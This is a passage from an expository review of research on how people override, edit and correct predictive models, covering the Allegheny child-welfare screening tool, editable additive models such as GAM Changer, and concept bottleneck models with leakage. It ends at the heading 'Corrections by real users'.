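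The recalculated scores may have another problem. Some scores changed because staff later updated who was involved in a case, for instance by naming a different person as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation prompted the update, the screening decision would have influenced the score that the researchers used to judge it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

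The best evidence that the extra investigations were worthwhile is how often they led to services. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This measure depends on the investigators' judgement rather than the model's scores, but no comparable measure exists for families whose reports staff dismissed.

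### Did staff reduce racial disparities?

More than half of the county's reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone, investigating every report at 15 or above and dismissing the rest. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 under the staff's actual decisions.

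The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis*, repeated the calculations. The main finding survived.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

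Under the score-only rule, the county would also have investigated more children, about 58% compared with roughly 47% under staff decisions, and investigating more families can by itself widen a gap. The corrected data allow a rough check of this effect. The mandatory label alone covered 26% of children, with a gap of 11.7 points. Interpolating between the mandatory label and the score-only rule suggests a gap of around 16 points at the staff's investigation rate, so the difference in rates explains only a little of the result.

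A more serious objection is that nobody had proposed to let the score decide. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison "purely theoretical". They used data from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the racial gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, though the study was peer-reviewed. The county's 2024 review, which relied on an earlier draft of the study, gave larger reductions of 46% for investigations and 73% for removals.

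Showing staff the score could reduce the racial gap in their decisions, even though the gap in the scores themselves was larger. Black children had higher scores on average, so following the score alone would have meant investigating many more of them. But before the tool, staff were 6 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same score. Seeing the score gave staff a reason to treat those two children alike, and they could still dismiss reports with high scores.

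But the two studies support different policies. Cheng and colleagues credit human discretion with keeping the gap smaller than the score alone would have made it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the reduction came mainly from high-risk reports, where the software usually selected an investigation by default and so left staff less discretion. The first study's data end in 2018, when the gap had hardly changed, so the later version of the tool may have mattered more than the original. A county would probably widen the gap by removing human review, and might also widen it by removing the defaults.

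Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily a better outcome, because children in one group may be in greater danger or need more help. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They estimated that, even among these children, staff were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children before the tool was introduced.

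### Measuring a correct decision

Cheng and colleagues originally reported that the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score would have been right for 48.4% and staff were right for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can be called more accurate, even at predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

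Those outcomes are also poor measures of whether the county should have investigated. Suppose an investigator finds a mother overwhelmed by debt and illness, arranges help, and the child stays safely at home. Because the child did not enter foster care, the investigation counts as unnecessary in the data. If the county dismisses a report and the child suffers but no one makes another report, the dismissal counts as correct. The county's decision also affects the outcome, since removals usually follow an investigation.

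Rittenhouse and colleagues found that wrongful investigations and wrongful dismissals became less common for both Black and white children after the launch. But they defined both errors by whether the child was later removed from home, so the same difficulty applies. Removal is still a better sign of danger than another phone call, because it is a serious step that a court has to order.

Cheng and colleagues found that staff made decisions with fundamentally different outcomes in mind, rather than trying to predict removals. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging staff by the tool's targets to scoring a player at a game they are not playing. That is a fair complaint about the accuracy figures, but it also makes staff decisions very hard to criticise, because any override that looks bad on one outcome might have served another. The bail researchers dealt with this problem by testing several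 ways of weighting misconduct, but the Allegheny studies have no agreed list of aims to test.

### Why staff override the tool

Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed Allegheny County's call screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to the county Department of Human Services review, screeners used the details of the allegation to work out what was happening in the family and why, then decided whether to rely on the score. An old criminal record that counts heavily in the model might matter little to their explanation. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post on research by Cheng and colleagues, one worker says that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Most of the workers described reducing disparities as a side effect of this kind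 of reasoning rather than a goal.

Screeners could already override the risk scores, and their complaints were mostly about process control. They did not know which facts the tool used or how it weighted them. Some ran it again with slightly different data to see how the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. They felt the county discounted their feedback. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, so they had less control in practice than their formal right to override suggested.

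Interviews can show what screeners believe about their overrides, but not whether the overrides were right. The county notes that screeners' guesses about how the tool worked were sometimes inaccurate. But the county had trained them on the tool, so this is as much a criticism of the training as of the screeners.

Screeners could also use re-runs as a hidden override, changing the inputs to get the score they wanted, as the court officers did with their answers. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) found similar practices in interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial decisions. According to the county's review, the screeners were trying to understand the tool, not manipulate it, but they could do either if they were free to change the inputs.

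### Why overrides may have helped here

The students who failed to correct large errors had the same nine facts as their model, whereas the screeners also had the caller's account and correct copies of records that were wrong in the model's data. An error caused by missing data is also unusually easy to catch, because a score of 4 looks wrong at once beside a file full of earlier reports.

The bail judges also had extra information, so having it is not enough by itself. The screeners' information may have been more relevant. A call about a child left alone last night bears directly on whether someone should visit, unlike the missing telephone numbers that swayed some judges.

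A randomised trial in Colorado supports the idea that such information works well alongside a score. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together* (2025), gave child-welfare workers access to a similar tool for some reports and not others. Access narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it also reduced hospital visits for child injuries. The results suggest that the score let workers concentrate on other parts of the allegation. Measuring injuries avoids much of the trouble with using removals as the standard. But the trial tested the effect of seeing a score and did not separate good overrides from bad ones. Only 4% of the children in that county's system were Black, so the finding on race rests on a small group.

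The score estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years, but a screener also has to consider whether the child is safe tonight and whether an investigator visited last week. Overriding the score on those grounds can be right even if the prediction is perfect. The bail judges had much less scope to justify overrides this way, because they had to consider only misconduct.

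Experience probably helped the screeners, mainly their experience of screening without a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners did not learn what happened to families after their recommendations, so they could recognise an input that contradicted the file but could not learn which kinds of family the model generally scored wrongly. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's launch, who have never worked without it, would do as well.

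The order of work may also have contributed. Screeners formed a recommendation before they ran the tool, and then a second person reviewed the recommendation and the score. This is close to what Agudo and colleagues recommend, although no study has separated its effect from that of better information.

Staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss reports labelled mandatory, but they still dismissed a third of them. Officials using the Catalan prison tool, which has a similar rule, reportedly seldom disagree with it. An approval rule probably deters fewer people where a supervisor reviews every case anyway.

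### The tool today

The county still uses the tool. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The 2024 review describes the predicted outcome more exactly, as a judge's order to remove the child from home. A supervisor who takes the web page literally may rely too heavily on the score when judging a child's safety.

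The county also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University, which it summarised in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). The evaluators compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points overall, falling for low-risk children and rising for high-risk ones. New reports within six months fell, but rose among children in abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. Removals also fell. The later period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and changes in county policy, and the evaluators could only partly adjust for these.

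Families cannot override the score, and some object to the tool altogether. The county's review describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others were mostly negative about such tools and wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use them. The Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* that federal officials had been examining the tool over concerns that it could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities.

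In its 2024 review, the county said it planned to train new staff in how the tool works, consider showing separate scores for different outcomes, and tell screeners when their overrides were improving or weakening their performance. That feedback would give screeners the information about outcomes they have lacked. But the county would first have to decide what counts as an improvement, and if it measured improvement by removals, it would be teaching screeners to focus on the outcome the model predicts instead of their own aims.

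## Additive risk models that users can read and edit

The Allegheny screeners could override the score, but they could not see which facts it used or how much each one counted. Some statistical models make both visible. An additive model's prediction is the sum of separate contributions, one for each input:

prediction = baseline + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Here *x*₁ might be a patient's age, and *f*₁ a curve that gives the contribution of each age. Kentucky's bail score was a very simple additive model, with a fixed number of points for each answer. Newer models can learn curves of almost any shape. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe a common training method. The software takes one input at a time, fits a very simple rule to the remaining error, adds a small fraction of that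 rule to the model and moves on to the next input. After up to several thousand rounds, it adds up the rules for age to get the age curve.

The age curve depends only on age, so one graph shows everything it contributes to any prediction. A doctor can ask why it dips at a certain point, and an editor can redraw it without changing the curve for blood pressure. Many additive models also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and these terms can be drawn as coloured maps. Anyone who edits the age curve in such a model also has to check the pairs that include age.

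A large neural network has no separate part for age that someone could edit. A post-hoc explanation, an approximate account produced afterwards by a separate method, may reveal that the model treats age strangely. But as Hsiao and colleagues point out, the explanation gives nobody a way to correct the problem.

### What an edit does to one patient's risk

When the outcome is a yes or a no, the terms usually add up to log-odds. This is the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A total score *s* converts to a probability *p* by

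*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)).

In an invented example, a model predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. One patient has asthma and a score of −2.3, which corresponds to a risk of about 9.1%. The asthma term contributes −0.3 to that score. If an editor deletes the term, the score rises to −2.0 and the risk to about 11.9%. In a hospital that admits patients whose risk is above 10%, the edit changes the recommendation from treatment at home to admission.

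The same deletion changes other patients' risks by different amounts:

| Patient with asthma | Score before and after | Risk before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Otherwise healthy | −5.3, −5.0 | 0.50%, 0.67% |
| The patient above | −2.3, −2.0 | 9.1%, 11.9% |
| Gravely ill | −0.3, 0.0 | 42.6%, 50.0% |

The edit always multiplies the odds by about 1.35, but that makes little difference to someone whose risk was tiny. An editor who looks only at the curve, which is drawn in log-odds, can easily misjudge how much an edit will change a person's risk.

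Deleting the asthma term also slightly changes the scores of patients without asthma. Developers usually shift each term so that it averages zero over the training data, which lets an editor remove the term without changing the average score. If a tenth of patients have asthma and the term adds −0.3 to their scores, it must add about +0.03 to everyone else's, and deleting it lowers those scores by the same amount.

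### The model that learned that asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but another system, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), explain that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

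The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing. The project's researchers knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they had no way to find out what else might need correcting. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective because pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, an additive model in which each variable's effect is a straight line, because they could read every weight and change the one for asthma.

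Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the project, using 46 facts about each. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspect that patients with these two conditions, like those with asthma, received earlier or more intensive care. They suggest either deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

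In this case, the readable model was at least as accurate as a random forest, a much less readable method. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the additive model gave the one who died a higher risk 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the random forest. On the earthquake data that Hsiao and colleagues used, however, the additive model scored 88% on the same measure, below the 92% of the best less readable model.

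Whether the asthma term needs correcting depends on what the model is for. In the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) described the unedited model as correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually receive, but a doctor deciding on admission needs to know who would die without that care. The records contain little evidence about this because hospitals seldom withheld care from people with asthma.

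Deleting the term therefore gives people with asthma the same score as otherwise identical patients, which probably still understates their risk without hospital care. Clinicians have to judge how far to redraw the term, because the data cannot show how these patients would have fared without that care, just as court records cannot show how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

### Why a deleted effect can survive, and whom an edit reaches

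Deleting the asthma term removes only what the model attributed to asthma. Many people with asthma also wheeze or have chronic lung disease, and the pneumonia model has inputs for both. Suppose the terms are −0.3 for asthma and −0.2 for chronic lung disease. After the deletion, the model still subtracts 0.2 from the risk score of a patient with asthma and chronic lung disease, although some of that reduction may come from the same intensive care.

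If the developers drop the asthma input and retrain the model, more of the effect can come back. The low death rate among asthma patients is still in the data, and training may now attribute it to lung disease, whose term might go from −0.2 to −0.4. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the graphs of the inputs correlated with it. It is probably safer to keep asthma in the model during training, so that its own term captures as much of the effect as possible, and then to edit its curve and inspect the related ones.

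Editing a model also affects many more people than overriding it. An override for one patient with asthma changes one decision, while deleting the asthma term changes the score of every patient with asthma, including those whose doctors had no objection to it. If the admission threshold is 10%, the deletion changes the recommendation for everyone with asthma whose predicted risk was between 7.6% and 10%. This helps when the model is wrong about the whole group, because nobody has to remember to correct it each time. But a fact about one patient, such as the daughter who is leaving town, doesn't justify changing the model for everyone.

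Hsiao and colleagues edited a model that estimated where the ground had slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model had learned that very shallow groundwater made sliding less likely, although waterlogged soil is physically more prone to slide. Only 21 of the training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres down, and two of those had slid. The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river with ones that followed the physics, and corrected the related pair terms. They then counted how many predictions the edits improved and how many they made worse.

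On the test sites, these edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 others wrong, so accuracy fell from 80% to 75%.

The researchers accept this in exchange for a model that agrees with physics. They suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, kept the ground still at sites where it should have moved. The same defence is stronger for pneumonia, because treatment altered the outcomes in the test data, so a model that is better for admissions could well look worse on old records. At Christchurch, the ground had in fact stayed still at the 78 sites where the edited model raised a new false alarm. The edits could still be right for places with different soil, but showing this would require data from other earthquakes.

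### GAM Changer

Editing the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors and other experts edit them on screen. The user sees one curve at a time, selects part of it, and can drag that part up or down, draw a straight line across it, make it only rise or only fall, level it with one end, or set it to zero.

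Three panels show the effects and history of users' edits. The first recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for all patients in a sample or for a chosen group such as women. The second shows how the patients affected by the edit differ from the rest. The third keeps a dated list of edits with the editor's reasons, and lets users restore any earlier version. Users must review all their edits before saving the model.

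Two physicians on the research team used the tool on medical models. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped after age 100 to about that of someone 30 years younger. There were very few patients that old, and a physician feared that using the model would deprive them of care. The team levelled the curve. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly classed two survivors among them as likely to die. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points. The panels also showed that a disproportionate share of those affected were women. The team also removed the effect of asthma, which it called a conservative edit because the true risk for patients with asthma may be above average.

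The other model, developed using records of 26,564 young patients, predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

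The physician rejected a straight line for breathing rate because it would have removed a plateau at moderately fast rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis, a fact that an accuracy panel could not have shown.

These cases show that physicians can find doubtful patterns in a model and change them for clinical reasons, but not that patients benefit. In the tool's formal evaluation, seven data scientists each spent about an hour editing a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool 6.1 for ease of use and 7.0 for enjoyment. They were probably more enthusiastic than most users would be, because they all built additive models at work already and the researchers had recruited them through the message board of a software library for such models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge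 that a model has to be judged by how it performs in its intended use, and they planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

The most useful result may be how much the seven participants disagreed. In the loan model, people with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than people with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of credit. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one to make the curve run in a single direction and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change the curve without asking finance experts, and another kept the general pattern but smoothed out its bumps. They all had the same model and tool, so a borrower's score would have depended on who edited the model.

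### Seeing how a model works compared with adjusting its output

Most people who use a model at work will never edit its curves, but they could still look at them. If people avoid models because they don't understand them, seeing the curves might make the models more acceptable. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* tested this by giving people the same choice as Dietvorst and colleagues had, between a model's forecasts and their own. The model was additive and predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day.

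The 280 participants learned that demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour and that the model's forecasts were off by 80 on average. Half also saw the model's curves. As in the original experiments, some participants could not change the forecasts, some could adjust each one within a limit (here 50 bicycles), and some could use them freely. The free-use group made no initial choice, so the comparison below covers the other 180 people.

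| What participants had | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Fixed forecasts | 51.1% |
| Forecasts adjustable by up to 50 bicycles | 73.9% |
| No view of the model's logic | 60.2% |
| A view of the model's curves | 63.9% |

The option to adjust raised uptake by almost 23 percentage points. Seeing the curves raised it by less than 4, which could easily be chance. The groups were small, so the margin of error is about 14 points, and seeing the curves could still have a moderate benefit. But the study is fairly good evidence that showing people a model's logic raises uptake less than letting them change its answer.

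The participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied the curves. The curves might be more useful to a doctor who could look up each term's contribution to a particular patient's predicted risk.

The average error was 128 bicycles with fixed forecasts, 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with free use. It was 109 for people who saw the curves and 116 for those who didn't, and that difference was not statistically significant either. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small.

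They also report that 68 people beat the model, 67 of whom had access to its forecasts. They suggest that these people had found and corrected the model's weaknesses. Luck could explain much of this, because someone who nudged each of the 20 forecasts slightly in a random direction would beat the model nearly half the time.

### Whether a clear model helps people catch its errors

Transparency could still be worth having if it helped people notice a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from an additive model. Some saw the amount it added for each bathroom, each square foot and so on, while others saw only its prediction. In the first three experiments, the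 model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. For ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the workings of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they were no more likely to follow it, although following it would have made them more accurate.

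The experiments used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether participants would catch the model's error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to ordinary American levels.

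In the third experiment, the difference disappeared. Participants had estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and they saw their own estimate again when they gave a final answer. The researchers wondered whether the model's workings had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the workings again corrected the model less than people who saw only the prediction. They corrected it more when they were warned, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

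This supports the idea of distraction but doesn't prove it. The result depends on very few unusual apartments, and the participants were lay people looking at a list of numbers. Pricing an apartment that way is quite different from spending an hour studying a curve, as the physician does in the sepsis example.

The researchers designed the test cases by reading the model. They saw how much it added for a bathroom and worked out which apartments it would misprice. Being able to read the model helped people who were looking for its faults in advance, but not people who were judging a single case. If that holds for professionals, hospitals should have someone study the curves before doctors use the model, and should warn doctors about unusual patients instead of showing them every term.

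### Who should hold the right to edit

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when ordinary users edit a model. In the study, 43 people worked with models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. The models followed branching rules rather than adding up terms. Participants who could rewrite the rules predicted the model's output correctly 88% to 93% of the time across the three tasks, compared with 62% to 77% for those who could only read them. But the rewritten rules were less accurate on the original data, at 59.8% compared with 78.9% for the original rules. When software suggested improvements to the users' rules, accuracy was 69.9%.

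Feddersen found a similar result with sales forecasters, who did the most damage when they could redraw the parts of a forecast. Neither group had a physician's knowledge, and Chen and colleagues' participants did bring the rules closer to a set of guidelines for each task. Still, both results suggest that people can make a model worse even as they understand it better and feel more comfortable with it.

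Letting every doctor edit also causes a practical problem. If they all share one model, a doctor who redraws a curve changes the scores that colleagues rely on, perhaps without their knowledge. If each has a private copy, a patient's score depends on which doctor is on duty, and each copy scores too few patients to show whether its edits help. The bail researchers could not reliably tell a good judge from a bad one after some 600 cases.

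A hospital can test a proposed edit on many more patients than one doctor sees. It can look for the cause of the odd pattern, list the patients whose recommendation would change, and ask clinicians who did not propose the edit to read a sample of those patients' files. It can also run the old and new versions side by side for a few months before anyone acts on the new one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the edit is sound, because an edit that matters greatly to 28 people barely changes it.

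Some questions will remain open. For example, no hospital can send people with asthma home to see how many die. Reviewers then have to decide which mistake they would rather make. For sepsis, Wang and colleagues' physician preferred false alarms to missed cases, but the researchers note that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening.

Institutions can misuse the right to edit too. Two of the data scientists in the GAM Changer study had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain their refusals to applicants, and at one of their firms a legal compliance team decided which inputs to keep. A model that is easier to defend to applicants is not necessarily fairer or more accurate. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards cannot stop someone from adding a harmful bias or manipulating predictions on purpose, and they call for research on how to audit edits.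 The record of edits would help an auditor only if the institution had to hand it over and the reasons in it were the real ones.

Institutions can also be slow, or ignore what users tell them, as the Allegheny screeners felt their county did. A committee that meets every three months cannot correct the model in time for a patient with asthma who arrives tonight. The case for letting only the institution edit the model is therefore much stronger if doctors can still override it in single cases and propose changes. The committee can also use these overrides to decide which parts of the model to review. If doctors keep admitting patients with asthma whom the model would send home, it should examine the asthma curve.

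## Neural networks that let users correct a concept or steer a search

Editing an additive model's age curve works because the editor understands what age means. A model receives an X-ray as a long list of brightness values, and no single value means anything to a doctor. Developers therefore usually build image models as deep neural networks, which have many layers that each compute new numbers by combining those from the layer before. The last layer produces the prediction.

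A doctor who wants such a network to rely less on bone spurs (bony growths at the edge of a joint) has no setting to turn down. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors in the final prediction, without reserving a number for bone spurs. Information about a spur may be spread over thousands of internal values that also respond to the shape of the joint or the exposure of the film. Turning down any one of those values would also change how the network responds to these other features.

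Researchers can sometimes find a concept in a trained network by using a probe, a small separate model that learns to detect the concept from the network's internal values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this on networks that identified birds in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their probes got about 9% of attributes such as wing colour wrong, compared with 3% for networks that had learned those attributes during training. Even an accurate probe would not have shown how to alter the internal values so that only one attribute changed.

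Post-hoc explanations have the same limit. A heat map might show that a knee's grade depended mostly on a patch at the edge of the joint. If the doctor thinks the patch is irrelevant, redrawing the map would not change the grade, because a separate method produced the map. The doctor could paint over the patch on the X-ray and run the network again, but the result would be hard to predict because the network has probably never processed an X-ray with a painted patch.

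Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations give people a false impression of power over the algorithms that judge them. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision. The applicant has learned something about the model but cannot change how it treats income. Lima and colleagues worry that others will then hold the applicant partly responsible for the result, and that developers could exploit this to escape blame. They base this argument on research into how people assign blame and do not test it directly.

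### From an image to named concepts to an outcome

Koh and colleagues instead build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the outcome from that list alone. Developers must train it on images that experts have labelled with both the concepts and the outcome. The trained model requires only the image. A user can replace any predicted concept, and the model then recalculates the outcome.

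In an invented example, a model scores three concepts on a knee X-ray from 0 to 3 and combines them into a grade for arthritis:

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing of the joint + 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification.

For one patient, the model scores narrowing at 1, spurs at 2 and calcification at 0, which gives a grade of 1.8. The clinic refers everyone above 1.5 to a surgeon. The doctor sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that score to 0. The grade falls to 0.8, and the patient no longer needs a referral.

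The doctor could have overridden the grade directly. To correct the concept, the doctor only has to judge whether there is a spur, and the model then weighs that against everything else. This helps most when people can recognise the concepts more easily than the outcome. For example, many people can see that a bird has a red wing without knowing its species. The correction also affects only this patient, unlike an edit to an additive model's curve.

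The correction changes the model's description of the knee, and the new grade doesn't predict what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might go along with arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong score for swelling could still make the grade more accurate.

The researchers' knee model used 36,369 data points and ten concepts to predict a grade from 0 to 3. Its typical error was about 0.42, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.44. The researchers then simulated a doctor's corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with the recorded ones in a fixed order. Correcting two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3.

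For birds, they used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 attributes. The best concept model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Corrections again produced a large gain in accuracy, though it took several. The researchers call these results optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same recorded attributes.

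The benefit depended on how they had trained the model. In one version, the second half learned from the true concepts, and in others it learned from the first half's predictions. The version that learned from true concepts did slightly worse on knees when nobody corrected anything, but did best after all ten corrections, presumably because the corrected values resembled those it had learned from. In a version that gave concept accuracy very little weight during training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

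More surprisingly, corrections helped less when the researchers replaced the second half of the knee model, a small neural network, with a weighted sum like the one in the invented example. They could not explain why, even though a doctor can work out in advance what a correction will do to a weighted sum.

### Scores that carry hidden information

A concept score can contain information about more than the concept it is named after. Suppose the knee model scores bone spurs between 0 and 1, and the screen shows "spur" for anything above 0.5. During training, the model might learn to give scores near 0.9 to spurs in badly worn joints and near 0.6 to spurs in healthier ones. The screen correctly shows "spur" in both cases, but the second half of the model can use the difference to predict the grade. A doctor who sets the score to 1 therefore also changes the hidden information about wear.

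Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could endanger cancer patients. A model recommends treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that, so it may learn to store clues about spread in the aggressiveness score. If a clinician then corrects that score, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

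Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on artificial data. Both predicted the concepts with more than 99% accuracy and the outcome with about 99%. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. One model matched the accuracy that the part predicting the outcome could have reached if trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short.

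To measure leakage, they compare how much the model's score reveals about the outcome with how much the true concept reveals:

leakage = share of uncertainty about the outcome that the score removes − share that the true concept removes.

If knowing whether a spur is present removes 20% of the uncertainty about the grade, and the model's spur score removes 35%, the leakage is 15 percentage points. A negative result counts as zero because it indicates a poorly learned concept. On eight datasets, more leakage went with worse results after correction, with correlations from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for simple artificial shapes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a related check on the concepts that should reveal least about the outcome. If the model's scores for these concepts predict the outcome better than the true values do, the scores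 contain extra information about it.

Developers can prevent most leakage by training the two halves separately and passing on only a yes or a no for each concept, though this may reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues' separately trained bird model misidentified 24.0% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained version. Leakage may account for some of that difference.

### Missing concepts and pathways around them

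Leakage often begins with an incomplete list of concepts. In the hospital discharge example, the doctor can't record that the daughter has left if the model has no concept for care at home. Developers can recover some of the accuracy lost to missing concepts by adding a bypass, a set of unnamed numbers computed from the input and used alongside the concepts to make the final prediction. But the bypass may also carry information about the named concepts, so when a user corrects one, the old information can still affect the prediction.

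The knee example shows how a true correction can then make the prediction worse. Suppose the model often misses spurs in badly worn joints, and the bypass has learned to compensate by adding 1.0 to the grade whenever the joint looks worn. A patient has narrowing of 1, no calcification, and spurs that should score 2 but that the model scores at 0. The grade is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.8, close to the true grade of 2. When the doctor corrects the spur score, the model adds another 1.0 and the grade rises to 2.8. The error grows from 0.2 to 0.8 because the model has counted the same spurs twice.

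In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested how common this is. They trained models with a bypass to predict 50 bird attributes, using 80 different selections from a list of 312. They then replaced the predicted attributes with the true ones, one at a time, in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, the models did worse on average after all 50 corrections than before any, and the harm was greater when the selected attributes explained less about the species.

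A known remedy is to penalise the model during training for errors that remain after every concept has been corrected. With this penalty, correcting every concept no longer made the model worse on average, but in 91.2% of correction sequences the model still did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. The researchers added a second penalty for any true correction that increases the error, which reduced the figure to 51.4%. The models identified about 78% of birds correctly under all three kinds of training.

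The 91.2% includes any increase in average error, however small, and the largest increases were usually slight. Still, users will seldom get past the intermediate stages. Few doctors would check 50 concepts for one patient, and *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32. Even without a bypass, correcting one concept and leaving related ones alone can produce a combination that was absent from the model's training data.

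Researchers disagree about whether developers should try to eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if corrections don't erase the extra information and each concept's own information stays in its own place. Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote Verghese's later paper, which proves that these conditions are not enough. It constructs cases in which the conditions hold almost perfectly but a true correction still does arbitrarily large harm. The proof shows that such models can exist, but the bird experiment is better evidence of how often true corrections would do harm in a real one.

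### Corrections by real users

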